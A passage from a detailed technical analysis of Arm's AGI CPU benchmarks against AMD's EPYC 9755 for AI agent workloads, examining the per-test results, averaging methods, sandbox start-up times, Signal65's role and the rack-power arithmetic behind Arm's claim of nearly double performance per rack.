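The October comparison doesn't show a general slowdown either. Databases with many simultaneous users use memory heavily, so they are a natural place to look for one, but HardverFokusz.hu reports that the AGI CPU was 12% behind the EPYC on the database MySQL and 5% behind on Milvus, a database that searches by similarity. The averages in Signal65's report also suggest there was none. According to 陶, they put Arm's lead at about 20% both per core and per processor. If the per-core figure came from cores running alone, Arm's 6% advantage in core count should have produced a lead of about 27%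 per processor, and more if the EPYC's cores slowed down badly together. This is only a rough check, because the averages are rounded and 陶 doesn't explain how Arm measured a single core. A proper test would run the same program on a growing number of cores on each processor, with SMT both on and off, and record how much work each core does.

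## What did Arm's seven tests measure, who ran them and what did they find?

Per chip, the AGI CPU beat the EPYC 9755 by about 20% on average, but the individual results varied widely. HardverFokusz.hu gives four of the seven. Arm's processor was 97% faster with fastText, a program that sorts text into categories, and 13% faster on SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks. It was 5% slower on the similarity-search database Milvus and 12% slower on MySQL.

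Arm described how it tests CPUs for agents in a white paper with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Signal65 presented the comparison with AMD in a separate report, which Arm commissioned.

### Component tests and whole tasks

陶 reports that Malhotra divided agents into five kinds of use: software engineering, enterprise automation, scientific research, personal assistants and robotics. Arm based the list on industry research, and the five uses make quite different demands on a CPU. 彦秋 lists financial analysis together with scientific research.

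The method uses two kinds of test. A component test loads one piece of software that agents rely on and measures how much work it completes. The components 郑 lists are web servers, databases, model serving (running an AI model and answering requests to it) and sandboxes. An end-to-end test runs whole agent tasks, such as repairing a program, with all the tools they need.

Component tests are easier to repeat and interpret. If a database is slow, an engineer has only one program to investigate. But a database running alone can fill the processor's caches with its own records, which it couldn't do if it shared the chip with a compiler and fifty sandboxes. Malhotra wanted both levels of testing for a similar reason. According to 陶, he said component tests can't show how the parts connect and work together in an agent's workflow.

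The method also links each stage of an agent's work to particular features of the processor:

- Calling tools depends on the work a core does per clock tick, on input and output, and on handling many operations at once.
- Orchestration, the job of keeping many agents and tools going, depends on how many tasks the CPU can run side by side and how busy it keeps its cores.
- Reasoning and planning happen mostly on the accelerator, with the CPU as "head node". Arm describes the head node as the place where software routes requests, prepares context and coordinates the accelerators. The speed of a single thread matters most here, along with caches and memory.

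Arm's choice of components looks reasonable, because researchers with other aims have picked similar software. Chang and colleagues used Milvus in two of their ten applications, one that answers questions from documents and one that does research. They also included a small agent that repairs programs. They found that sandboxes and search engines for stored documents often account for most of an agent's delay and cost.

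The tests cover the five uses unevenly, though. The end-to-end benchmarks that 郑 names, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, consist mainly of technical work on a computer. Neither simulates a customer-support agent or a personal assistant, although Malhotra counts those among the uses where the AGI CPU is strongest. A buyer interested in those uses has to rely on the component tests. Support agents query databases constantly, and the one result for an ordinary database favours AMD. Neither the end-to-end benchmarks nor the component tests include an obvious counterpart to robotics.

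### Throughput within a time limit

Operators have to balance throughput against the response times they have promised, and Malhotra wants CPU tests to reflect that trade-off. A tester can add agents a few at a time and record both the total output and the response times. The useful result is the output at the last step before responses become too slow. Malhotra estimates that a core can support one or two coding agents, which suggests where that point may lie. He expects a core to support more agents if they do business or personal-assistant work.

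The choice of time limit can determine which processor scores higher. For example, the invented EPYC core from the explanation of multithreading does 100 units of work per second with one thread, or 70 on each of two threads. Suppose a tool call takes one second with the core to itself. Two calls sharing the core would then take 1.43 seconds each. A limit of 1.5 seconds lets the core run calls in pairs and finish 140 in 100 seconds, but a limit of 1.2 seconds forces it to run them one at a time and finish only 100. An Arm core of the same speed, which has no second thread, would finish 100 under either limit.

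So a relaxed limit could give the EPYC up to 40% more output in this example on the same hardware. A strict limit is legitimate if customers need fast answers, but it favours a processor without multithreading, and neither 陶, 彦秋 nor 郑 gives the limits that Arm used.

Adiletta and colleagues point out that filling a CPU's idle time with other jobs, as packing agents closely does, makes better use of the hardware but doesn't speed up the agent's own work. It also requires a supply of other useful jobs.

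The number of agents a processor can run depends heavily on how much hardware each agent gets, and some commercial agents seem to get far more than one core. *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI's dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC* (Downing, 2026) reported on test scores that someone uploaded from inside the agent's virtual machines, each of which apparently had nine cores and nearly 10 GB of memory. If every machine kept nine physical cores to itself, an EPYC 9755 would have room for 14 of them, compared with 128 to 256 agents at one or two per core. Cloud operators usually let virtual machines share physical cores, so the true number is probably in between.

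### A coding benchmark without grades

SWE-bench normally measures how well an AI model programs. A Princeton-led team built it in 2023 from 2,294 real problem reports in twelve Python projects. The model must change a project's code so that the project's tests pass, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves. Terminal-Bench, from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, is similar but covers a wider range of command-line work, such as setting up a server.

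That score isn't useful for comparing CPUs, because the same model gives equally good answers whether an Arm or an AMD processor runs its tools. The relevant measure is how quickly the processor copies the project, searches the files and runs the tests. A 13% lead on SWE-bench therefore doesn't mean that agents on Arm's chip solve 13% more problems.

*AgentPerfBench* (2026), which uses both benchmarks to test how fast GPUs serve a model, reports a median of 85 turns per session for SWE-bench and 61 for Terminal-Bench. In a typical SWE-bench turn, the model received 9,995 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 32. In a typical Terminal-Bench turn, it received 7,811 and wrote 31. That output is about enough for one command, so the CPU has to carry out dozens of commands per session, most of them presumably small.

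Choi and colleagues counted 7 to 37 rounds in their coding tasks, far fewer than 85. The agent software, the model and the choice of problems probably explain the difference. Two companies can therefore both report a result "on SWE-bench" after running very different workloads on their processors.

Even repeating a test with the same agent is difficult, because a model doesn't always produce the same output. The agent might run the project's tests four times today and nine times tomorrow, which would change the CPU's workload by far more than 13%. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed this by recording the behaviour of real agents and replaying it on each system they tested. Their tool comes with eight applications, including coding and research agents. Adiletta and colleagues used a similar technique in their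 coding experiment.

Leaving out the accelerator also reduces the variation. In *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, Roach (2026) set out to measure how much agent work a CPU completes without a GPU, ten days after Tom's Hardware covered Arm's results. He presented it as a first attempt, which suggests this kind of testing is new.

Reporters who covered the results didn't mention whether Arm's testers used a live model or recordings. The testers would have needed many runs with a live model to separate a 13% difference from chance, but only a few with recordings.

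However, the 13% very probably doesn't measure the full time a user waits. In the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues timed, tool calls took at most 24% of the total. To complete whole tasks at 1.13 times the old speed, a new CPU would have to run those tools almost twice as fast, which is very unlikely with these two processors. If tools took the full 24% and only they ran 13% faster, the task would take about 3% less time, saving some 13 seconds in eight minutes. A user would hardly notice, but an operator with thousands of agents might, because each processor could serve more of them.

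### The results for each program

The last column of the table converts the four results into the number of AGI CPUs that would do the work of 100 EPYC 9755s.

| Test | What the software does | AGI CPU against EPYC 9755 | AGI CPUs to match 100 EPYCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Sorts text into categories | 97% ahead | about 51 |
| SWE-bench | Repairs faults in Python programs | 13% ahead | about 88 |
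| Milvus | Finds stored items similar to a query | 5% behind | about 105 |
| MySQL | Stores and looks up records | 12% behind | about 114 |

HardverFokusz.hu is the only outlet mentioned here that printed these separate figures. Its short article contains mistakes, such as dating the chip's launch to October 2024. It gives the same 20% average as 陶 and Uko.

The remaining three tests probably include Terminal-Bench, a web server and a software cache, which keeps frequently used data in memory. 郑 and 陶 mention all of these when describing the method. The four known results and the overall average imply that Arm led by an average of about 16% or 24% in the remaining three tests, depending on how Arm calculated the 20%.

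MySQL is the easiest result to explain, because databases gain a lot from the EPYC's multithreading and should also benefit from its larger shared cache. HardverFokusz.hu says the 12% refers to throughput, so it doesn't measure how long any one query took.

The SWE-bench result isn't surprising either. If both kinds of core did the same work per clock cycle, Arm would lead by 13% if the EPYC ran at about 3.0 GHz, a plausible speed under heavy load. This doesn't prove the cores are equally good, because a different clock speed would lead to a different conclusion.

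One might have expected AMD to win by more on Milvus, a database that represents each text as a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. To answer a query, Milvus compares the query's vector with many stored ones. The software Chang and colleagues used to produce such vectors normally makes them 1,024 numbers long. An EPYC core needs 64 of its widest operations to go through one vector of that length, and an Arm core needs 256.

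Yet the EPYC was only slightly faster. Both processors may have spent most of their time fetching vectors from memory instead of comparing them. At four bytes per number, each vector takes 4 kilobytes, so ten million of them take 40 gigabytes, far more than any cache can hold. Arm's faster memory could then make up for much of its disadvantage in arithmetic. AMD's lead might well be larger with a collection that fits in the caches.

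### Why is fastText so much faster?

Facebook, now Meta, released fastText in 2016. The program stores a table of vectors, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To classify a sentence, it looks up the vectors of the words, averages them and picks the category that best fits the average. An agent system might use it to identify the language of a message or to pass a request to the right tool. It runs fast enough on a CPU that it doesn't need a GPU.

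The specifications don't explain a 97% lead. Arm's processor has up to 38% more memory bandwidth. It has at most 26% more clock ticks per second across all its cores, and that assumes the EPYC runs at its base speed. The EPYC's wide arithmetic units should have given it an advantage in running a small AI model, though fastText does so little arithmetic for each lookup that they may not matter.

Differences in cache may partly explain the results. The EPYC's 512 MB of shared cache is split into sixteen 32 MB caches, each serving the eight cores on one chiplet. A database can benefit from all 512 MB if different chiplets work on different records. But if all the cores read the same table, each chiplet fills its cache with copies of the same entries. fastText's standard language-recognition model takes up 126 MB, about four times the size of one chiplet's cache, but it could just fit into Arm's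 128 MB.

Training fastText would cause a different problem, because all its threads change the same table without waiting for one another. Each time a core changes an entry, any copies on other chiplets become out of date, and the cores there have to fetch the new version. That can add up to a lot of traffic on the EPYC 9755, which has sixteen chiplets to the Arm processor's two.

Both explanations are guesses, but a tester could check them easily. A much smaller table would fit into every chiplet's cache, and running a separate copy of the program on each chiplet would stop the traffic between them. If Arm's lead survived both changes, the next thing to check would be how the testers compiled the program. If an EPYC owner could fix the cause by changing a setting, the 97% would reflect that setting more than the processor.

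The fastText test probably belongs to the reasoning and planning group. According to 陶, this group includes vector databases and caches and has the highest average per rack, 2.2, even though Milvus, one of its tests, favours AMD. Another test in the group must have strongly favoured Arm, and fastText is the obvious candidate.

### How much of the 20% comes from fastText?

With only seven tests, one extreme result can move the average a long way. How far depends on the type of average. For each test, let r be Arm's speed divided by AMD's, so that fastText has r = 1.97 and MySQL has r = 0.88. Then:

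- Arithmetic mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7
- Geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₇)^(1/7)

Engineers usually prefer the geometric mean for comparing speeds. Suppose one chip is twice as fast as another in one test and half as fast in a second. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the first chip appears to lead by 25%. If you divide the other way round, the second chip appears to lead by 25%. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so neither chip leads.

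Neither HardverFokusz.hu nor 陶 specifies which type of mean produced the 20%. The table shows how removing one known result changes the average under each type of mean.

| Test left out | Average lead if the 20% is arithmetic | Average lead if the 20% is geometric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| fastText | 7% | 10% |
| SWE-bench | 21% | 21% |
| Milvus | 24% | 25% |
| MySQL | 25% | 26% |

Without fastText, the lead falls by at least half, to between 7% and 10%. No other known result has nearly as much influence. The median, the middle of the seven results, gives a similar picture if the average is an arithmetic mean, because it then can't be higher than about 16%, whatever the three remaining results are. If the average is a geometric mean, the limit is about 24%.

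It is reasonable to include fastText, because programs that classify text are a normal part of agent systems, and an operator who runs many of them would benefit from a processor that runs them twice as fast. But an equal average gives these programs a seventh of the weight, and they seem unlikely to take up a seventh of the CPU time in a typical agent system.

Both 陶 and 郑 report that Arm recommends no particular weighting of the different uses and wants customers to choose the tests that resemble their own work. But Arm advertises an average over the seven tests, which is itself a weighting.

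A buyer can replace it with a calculation based on their own servers. Take an operator whose EPYCs spend half their time on MySQL, a quarter on Milvus and a quarter on coding tasks like those in SWE-bench. To find how long the same number of AGI CPUs would need for that work, divide each share by Arm's relative speed and add up the results:

0.5 / 0.88 + 0.25 / 0.95 + 0.25 / 1.13 ≈ 1.05

The AGI CPUs would take about 5% longer, so the EPYC is faster for this operator. If work like fastText's took up a tenth of the time and the other shares shrank accordingly, the two would be about equal. This assumes that the programs don't slow one another down when they share a processor, which only a test of the whole system can confirm.

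Arm deserves credit for publishing two results in which its processor lost. It could have dropped MySQL or replaced it with another database to get more flattering figures. The losses make it less likely that Arm chose the tests purely for their outcome, though they can't show whether it tried others first.

### Settings that could change the results

Server benchmark results depend on how testers set up the machines. The accounts by HardverFokusz.hu, 陶, 彦秋 and 郑 omit the software versions, the memory configurations and whether multithreading was on.

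Multithreading could make the largest difference. AMD says it usually improves performance by 30–50%. If the testers switched it off, and it would have added 30% across the seven tests, turning it on would change Arm's average lead of 20% into a deficit of about 8% (1.20 / 1.30 ≈ 0.92). Nothing in the press accounts suggests that they switched it off, and the EPYC's good result with MySQL is some evidence that they left it on. Multithreading would also help less in tests with strict time limits.

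A buyer who needs two memory modules per channel would also have slower memory than a test machine with one, and might see a smaller lead in programs that use memory heavily.

Software also affects the results. Programmers have spent decades tuning common server programs for x86, and a version compiled for a specific processor can run much faster than a general one. For a fair comparison, testers should tune both machines with equal care and publish the settings, so that AMD or anyone else with an EPYC could repeat the tests and challenge the results.

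### Starting a sandbox

Arm also tested how quickly each processor creates sandboxes. 陶 reports that the AGI CPU cut the delay by up to 45%. This result is separate from the seven because the comparison was with a different AMD processor, the EPYC 9965, which has 192 compact cores with a lower top speed than those of the 9755.

To create a container, the operating system has to set up a separate view of the files, the network and the running programs, impose limits on memory and processor time, and start the first process. Arm tried this in three situations:

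- In a cold start, the system creates the sandbox from scratch. The files it needs may still be in storage.
- In a warm start, some of the preparation is already complete, or the files are already in memory.
- With several containers per core, sandboxes compete for the same physical core while they start and run.

In all three, according to 陶, using sandboxes added far less work on Arm's processor than on AMD's. He doesn't say which one produced the 45%, and "up to" means the other results were lower.

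The figure doesn't transfer directly to the EPYC 9755. Many of the steps in starting a container have to happen one after another, so single-core speed matters. The 9755 reaches 4.1 GHz, but that is only 11% faster than the 9965's 3.7 GHz. If start-up time depended on clock speed alone, Arm's best result would fall from 45% against the 9965 to about 39% against the 9755. Arm would still have a clear lead, which clock speed doesn't explain.

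How much an operator gains from faster sandbox creation depends on how long each sandbox runs. If an EPYC took 200 milliseconds to create one and Arm's processor took 110, a support agent that then did one second of CPU work would finish in 1.11 seconds instead of 1.20, so each core could handle 8% more requests. 陶 gives a similar example, in which faster sandbox creation lets a company process more support tickets in the same time. Saving 90 milliseconds is irrelevant to an eight-minute coding task, and a faster processor may do little about the much longer start-up delays that Zheng and colleagues traced to large disk images.

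### Who did the measuring?

Accounts of Signal65's role differ. HardverFokusz.hu writes that Signal65's independent analysis confirmed the results, although the firm ran no hardware tests of its own. Arm says on its product page that Signal65 tested and validated the results in collaboration with Arm. 彦秋 reports that Malhotra, at the October briefing, presented the report as independent research with independent verification by a third party.

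Arm may have run the programs while Signal65 checked the data, calculations and reasoning, which would reconcile these accounts. Such a review can catch a spreadsheet error, a comparison of unlike configurations or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. It is much less likely to reveal that the EPYC would have run faster with another memory layout or a newer version of the software, because that requires testing on a real machine. Until it is clear who operated the servers, it is safer to treat the measurements as Arm's own.

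A writer at Signal65 called for third-party validation in a TechSpot article in March. Signal65 later did that work, with Arm as its client.

Signal65 has also made a case for AMD's EPYC. Its *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (February 2026) reports hands-on tests of two servers with the same GPUs and nearly the same specifications. The main difference was the CPU, which was AMD's in one of the two. Signal65 clearly has no fixed loyalty to either company, but that is only weak evidence that any single report is impartial. Whoever commissions a comparison can usually influence which rival, programs and unit of measurement it uses, and an honest analyst may then confirm a result that another choice would have changed.

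The February report is also a better model for testing a CPU, because an analyst with two nearly identical machines in the laboratory can change a setting and see its effect.

Arm's three partners put their names to the method, but that does not mean they endorse the comparison with AMD. None of them is a neutral judge of Arm's server chips. At the launch, Arm named Meta as its lead partner and customer for the AGI CPU and as the chip's co-developer, and OpenAI as a launch partner. Fujitsu designs server processors based on Arm's instruction set.

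On the other hand, Meta and OpenAI run agents on a huge scale and lose money if they buy the wrong hardware, so they have good reason to want realistic tests. OpenAI also doesn't seem committed to Arm, if Downing is right that its dots agent runs on EPYC processors.

The AGI CPU's win on fastText gives some reason for suspicion, because Meta made the program and helped develop the chip. But Meta would naturally want a processor that runs its own software well, and Arm openly tunes its designs for its customers' software. 陶 reports that since 2018 Arm has worked with large cloud operators to find out which programs they run and has improved its cores to suit them. Meta is also one of the biggest users of MySQL, the program on which the AGI CPU did worst.

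### Malhotra's reply

At the briefing, 彦秋 asked Malhotra whether the industry was getting further from a common standard, given that AMD and Intel have their own tests for agents. Malhotra replied that Arm was offering a method as a practical starting point, not a formal standard or a single benchmark. He advised customers to check how the components they use perform rather than rely on one score. He added that the work would continue because new benchmarks for agents appear almost every week or two.

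This is sensible advice, but 陶 is more sceptical about the company's role. He compares the method to an exam syllabus and says that Arm, having handed in its paper first, now wants its approach to become the marking scheme. 郑 cautions that only more experience with real applications will show whether a lead in benchmarks makes agents faster or cheaper to run.

Malhotra also said at the briefing that choosing a different CPU for every use doesn't scale, because uses keep changing, and that most of the market needs one balanced processor. That argument is reasonable for a cloud provider that can't predict what its customers will run, but less helpful to a company with a few large, stable workloads, which can measure them on both processors and ignore the average.

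## How does a 20% lead per processor become almost double per rack?

Arm's figure of 1.99 combines the 20% lead per processor with the number of servers that a modelled 24 kW rack can power.

### The rack model

A model of this kind needs two formulas:

- Servers per rack = usable rack power / power per server, rounded down
- Rack ratio = (work per Arm server / work per AMD server) × (Arm servers per rack / AMD servers per rack)

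If both makes of server contain the same number of processors, the first bracket in the second formula averages 1.20. For the other bracket, HardverFokusz.hu reports 21 to 23 Arm servers against 13 AMD servers, with each AMD server drawing 1,700 W.

| Arm servers | AMD servers | Ratio of server counts | Rack ratio with a 20% lead per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 22 | 13 | 1.69 | 2.03 |
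| 23 | 13 | 1.77 | 2.12 |

None of the three gives exactly 1.99. That ratio would require 1.99 / 1.20 ≈ 1.66 times as many Arm servers, or about 21.6 for every 13 from AMD. Either the 20% is loosely rounded or the number of Arm servers varied between tests. It would vary if Arm's servers drew more power in some tests than in others, from about 1,040 W (23 servers) to 1,140 W (21 servers).

Most of the advantage therefore comes from the server count. If the two processors were equally fast, Arm's rack would still do 66% more work. The ratio of server counts, 1.66, is very close to the ratio of the processors' TDPs, 1.67 (500 W to 300 W). That is partly a coincidence, since a server's other parts use a lot of power too.

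Ignoring the rounding, the rack's power budget cancels out of the formulas:

Rack ratio ≈ (work per watt of an Arm server) / (work per watt of an AMD server)

So "double the performance per rack" means that Arm's whole server does about twice as much work per watt. The per-rack comparison adds only rounding and the assumption that a rack runs out of power before it runs out of space.

Malhotra explained the result slightly differently, according to 陶. He said each Arm core uses less power, so more cores fit in the rack, and multiplying the performance per core by the number of cores gives roughly double. For the 136-core model, this calculation doesn't quite match Arm's claim of almost double. With two processors per server, 21 Arm servers have 5,712 cores, 1.72 times the 3,328 cores in 13 AMD servers. A 20% lead per core would then give a rack ratio of 2.06, or 2.26 with 23 Arm servers.

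The numbers would be consistent if Arm had tested its 128-core model, which has the same 300 W TDP. That would also explain why the lead is about 20% both per core and per processor. If Arm used the 136-core model, its lead per core on a fully loaded processor is probably closer to 13%.

### Arm wins per rack even where it loses per processor

With 21 Arm servers in one rack and 13 EPYC servers in the other, an EPYC would have to be 62% faster than an AGI CPU for the two racks to tie. The EPYC was faster in two of the four tests with known results, but by far less than 62%.

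| Test | AGI CPU against EPYC 9755, per processor | Rack ratio with 21–23 Arm servers |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 97% ahead | 3.2–3.5 |
| SWE-bench | 13% ahead | 1.8–2.0 |
| Milvus | 5% behind | 1.5–1.7 |
| MySQL | 12% behind | 1.4–1.6 |

陶 and 彦秋 give Arm's own averages for three groups of tests. The last column below shows each average divided by the ratio of server counts.

| Group | Rack ratio | Implied result per processor |
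|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1.7 | 4% behind to 5% ahead |
| Reasoning and planning | 2.2 | 24–36% ahead |
| End-to-end agent tasks | 2.0 | 13–24% ahead |

In tool calls, then, the two processors are about equally fast, and practically all of Arm's lead comes from fitting in more servers. (Two tool-call tests, three for reasoning and planning and two end-to-end tests would reproduce the overall average of 1.99, though other splits come close.)

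The October model describes a rack of CPU-only servers, where, according to Malhotra, tool calls usually run, so the tool-call figure may be the most relevant. In a rack that also contains accelerators, the accelerators use much of the power and largely determine how many CPUs the operator needs, so saving 200 W per CPU wouldn't let the operator install 66% more of them. The 2.2 figure has some relevance too, because vector databases and caches can also run on CPU-only servers, but it isn't a result for racks full of accelerators.

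### What is in the servers?

Arm's reference server, the two-processor blade from the March launch, is the best available guide to its side of the calculation. Arm designed it for other manufacturers to copy. Agrawal's *Introducing the Arm AGI CPU 1OU Dual Node Reference Server* gives a nominal power of 1,100 W for the whole chassis, which is about 4.5 cm tall. The two processors account for 600 W, at 300 W each, which leaves 500 W for everything else.

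AMD's 1,700 W server almost certainly has two processors as well. Two EPYC 9755s account for 1,000 W, leaving 700 W for other parts. A server with one would use 1,200 W on them, which is hard to believe without an accelerator. The published ratios also make sense only if both companies' servers have the same number of processors. If Arm's servers had two each and AMD's had one, the rack ratio would be about 4. The comparison is therefore probably between 42–46 AGI CPUs and 26 EPYCs per rack.

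At 1,100 W each, 21 of Arm's reference servers fit into 24 kW and use 23.1 kW. A 22nd would fit if each server drew 10 W less. Fitting 23 would require each to draw no more than 1,043 W, so the nominal 1,100 W accounts for the lower end of the range but not the upper end.

There are several ways to arrive at a server's power:

- A rating is the manufacturer's figure for the whole machine. It usually includes a safety margin, because an operator who installs too many servers can trip a circuit breaker.
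- An estimate adds up the expected power of the parts.
- A measurement comes from a meter while the server runs a particular program, so it changes with the program.

Any of them can be reasonable if the same one is used for both machines. The press accounts don't specify which one Arm used. The range of 21 to 23 suggests that Arm's power was measured or estimated separately for each test, whereas AMD's round 1,700 W looks more like a rating or a single maximum. If Arm's figure was a measurement and AMD's was a rating, the model overstates Arm's lead. This is a guess from three numbers, but a sceptical buyer should ask Arm about it first.

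A buyer might also ask why AMD's server uses 200 W more outside its processors. Fans may explain some of the difference, because they have to cool 1,000 W of processors instead of the 600 W in Arm's server. But Agrawal writes that 500 W x86 processors need a chassis two units tall (a unit is the standard measure of height in a rack). A taller chassis has room for larger fans, which generally move air more efficiently than the ten small ones in Arm's server.

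Another possible reason is the equipment. Arm's specification lists twelve 64 GB memory modules, presumably for each processor. That makes 768 GB, or 5.6 GB per core. An AMD server with more memory, more drives or a faster network card would use more power for reasons that have nothing to do with the processor. (The listed memory is also DDR5-8000, which provides 768 GB/s per processor, somewhat below the 845 GB/s that Arm's chip can reach with the fastest modules.)

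Extra equipment reduces Arm's advantage even when both servers get the same amount. Without rounding the number of servers per rack, a 1,100 W Arm server and a 1,700 W AMD server give Arm 1.85 times AMD's performance per rack. If an operator adds 400 W of memory and network cards to each, the servers draw 1,500 W and 2,100 W, and the ratio falls to 1.68.

The number of servers that fit within the power budget also depends on where power is measured. Arm's reference server takes its electricity from a 48-volt metal bar at the back of the rack. Equipment elsewhere in the rack converts the mains supply to 48 volts and loses some energy as heat. A conventional server has its own power supply, so a meter at the wall socket includes its conversion losses. If the conversion for Arm's rack wastes 4%, each 1,100 W server uses 1,146 W of the budget, and 20 fit instead of 21.

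An owner may run Arm's processors above the preset 300 W. Agrawal describes a circuit board built for 350 W processors and a cooling system that can cool them in 40 °C air. At 350 W per processor, each server would need about 1,200 W, and only 20 servers would fit in the rack. The 20% lead and the power figure therefore need to come from the same power setting.

### 13 AMD servers or 14?

Dividing 24,000 W by 1,700 W gives 14.1, so the rack should hold 14 AMD servers. HardverFokusz.hu reports 13 and gives no reason. A 14th server would lower the rack ratio from 1.99 to 1.85.

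The simplest explanation is that 1,700 W is a rounded figure. Fourteen servers fit only if each draws 1,714 W or less, so an actual draw of 1,720 W would allow only 13.

Or the model may include a power reserve, for instance for the network switch that connects the servers. A reserve of 500 W leaves 23,500 W, enough for 13 AMD servers at 1,700 W each or 21 Arm servers at 1,100 W each. Any reserve above 200 W and up to 900 W gives the same server counts. With a larger reserve, only 20 Arm servers would fit at their nominal power.

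Both explanations for the missing server are innocent, but it shows how much rounding matters when a rack holds so few servers. With the same processors in the same 1,100 W and 1,700 W servers, and no power held in reserve, a 10 kW rack would hold nine Arm servers or five AMD servers, for a per-rack performance ratio of 2.16. A 12 kW rack would hold ten or seven, for a ratio of 1.71.

An operator with many racks can avoid most of this by giving some racks slightly more power and others slightly less. Ten racks with a combined 240 kW could support 218 Arm servers or 141 AMD servers, and the performance ratio would be 1.86.

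### What happens if the assumptions change?

The table starts from the published ratio of 1.99 and changes the inputs. The AMD counts assume no reserve, except in the cases that keep the reported count of 13.

| Assumption | AMD servers | Rack ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 13 | 1.99 |
| A 14th AMD server fits | 14 | 1.85 |
| AMD servers draw 1,500 W | 16 | 1.62 |
| AMD servers draw 1,400 W | 17 | 1.52 |
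| No fastText | 13 | about 1.8 |
| No fastText, and a 14th AMD server fits | 14 | about 1.7 |
| No fastText, and AMD servers draw 1,400 W | 17 | about 1.4 |
| Arm's processors run at 350 W but are no faster | 13 | 1.85 |

AMD's server would draw 1,500 W if its other parts used 500 W, as Arm's do. It would draw 1,400 W if its two EPYCs also averaged 450 W each during the tests instead of their full 500 W. That is plausible for programs that leave cores waiting, but Arm's processors might then draw less than 300 W too. A 500 W reserve would leave room for one fewer AMD server in each case, raising the ratio to 1.72 at 1,500 W and 1.62 at 1,400 W.

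Leaving out fastText cuts the average lead per processor by at least half, but the rack ratio only falls to about 1.8, because the lead per processor was the smaller part of the rack advantage. AMD's server power matters more, so it is the most important number for a buyer to check.

Even if an AMD server used only the 1,000 W for its two processors, with nothing for memory, fans or other parts, a 24 kW rack would hold 24 servers and Arm's rack would still be about 8% ahead on average. AMD could catch up only if the EPYCs drew well below their rated power or if the buyer ran programs that favour them, such as MySQL.

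An owner can make an EPYC use less power by slowing it down. In the idealised case from the explanation of processor power, cutting the clock speed and voltage by 10% saves 27% of the power. Each AMD server would then need about 1,430 W, and 16 would fit in the rack. At 90% of their normal speed, they would do the work of 14.4 full-speed servers, 11% more than the original 13.

The owner of the Arm rack can do the same, but gains less because the processors account for a smaller part of each server's power. Twenty-five slower Arm servers would do the work of 22.5 at full speed, about 4% more than before. The rack ratio would then be about 1.9, so running the EPYCs at full power in a power-limited rack makes AMD look only slightly worse than it needs to.

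### Racks with more power

The 36 kW air-cooled rack from Arm's launch holds 30 of the two-processor servers. Arm calls this rack "standard" in its product brief. Electronic Design's *Arm Now Sells Hyperscaler Server Chips* also describes a 200 kW liquid-cooled rack from the server manufacturer Supermicro.

| Rack | AGI CPUs | Cores | Rack power per CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| October model, 24 kW | 42–46 | 5,712–6,256 | 522–571 W |
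| Air-cooled, 36 kW | 60 | 8,160 | 600 W |
| Liquid-cooled, 200 kW | 336 | 45,696 | 595 W |

The liquid-cooled rack holds 5.6 times as many processors as the air-cooled one and has 5.6 times the power. Liquid cooling lets an operator pack more processors into the same floor space, but in these designs it hardly changes how many processors a kilowatt supports.

The October model allows less power per processor than either rack Arm has presented as a product. The air-cooled rack's 30 servers need 33 kW at 1,100 W each, which leaves 3 kW, or a twelfth of the 36 kW budget, for other equipment and a safety margin. Setting aside a twelfth of 24 kW would leave 22 kW, enough for 20 Arm servers but only 12 from AMD. The rack ratio would then be 2.0, so a more cautious model doesn't necessarily hurt Arm. If only Arm's rack had the larger reserve, the ratio would fall to 1.85, with 20 Arm servers against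 13 from AMD.

The 36 kW rack also allows a rough check of Arm's launch claim of "more than 2x". With 33 kW available for servers, the rack would hold 19 AMD servers, compared with 30 of Arm's. Combined with the 20% lead per processor, that gives Arm 1.89 times AMD's performance per rack. The October figures therefore wouldn't have supported the launch claim for this rack, although that claim wasn't specifically about the EPYC 9755.

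### What if space runs out first?

Neither AMD's nor Arm's servers come close to filling the 24 kW rack. Many racks have 42 units of space. Thirteen AMD servers, each two units tall, take up 26 units, and 21 to 23 of Arm's compact one-unit servers take up 21 to 23. Arm's compact design therefore contributes nothing to the 1.99 ratio.

Fitting more processors into the same space would contribute a great deal in a rack with plenty of power and cooling. Suppose 40 rack units are free for servers. Arm's reference design would fit 80 processors in them and need 44 kW, while AMD's two-unit servers would fit 40 and need 34 kW. With twice as many processors and a 20% lead on each, Arm's rack would do 2.4 times as much work as AMD's, but it would use more power.

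That result depends on the chassis. Arm has also designed a conventional two-unit server that holds two processors, and it lists similar machines from Lenovo and Supermicro. Twenty of those would fit in the 40 units, the same number as AMD's, and Arm's lead would shrink to the 20% per processor. On MySQL, AMD's rack would be faster. An operator with liquid cooling could probably also fit more than two EPYCs in two units, since they need a taller chassis largely because of air cooling.

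Some operators may not be able to use Arm's compact reference server, because it is made for 21-inch racks with the 48-volt supply and many existing data centres have 19-inch racks. They would probably buy the two-unit servers instead, and 23 of those would need 46 rack units. If only 40 units are free, the rack would run out of space at 20 Arm servers, before it reaches 24 kW. It would then have 1.85 times the performance of a rack with 13 AMD servers.

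AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* also compares processors by the rack, using a fixed budget of 100 kW, at which rounding has very little effect. For its current generation, AMD chose the 192-core EPYC 9965 rather than the 9755, and argued that more cores within the same power budget mean more total output. Arm's October comparison therefore used a different processor from the one AMD itself picked for a rack with limited power.

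## Would the result hold against newer processors and in other tests?

Arm's lead per rack would probably shrink from 1.99 times to about 1.5 times against AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, which is the same age as the 9755. It would be about 1.1 or 1.2 times against the 256-core EPYC that AMD launched in July 2026. These are estimates because Arm's seven results cover only the EPYC 9755, and any wider comparison has to use figures from tests that AMD, Intel and Nvidia ran to promote their own processors.

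### Was the EPYC 9755 a fair opponent?

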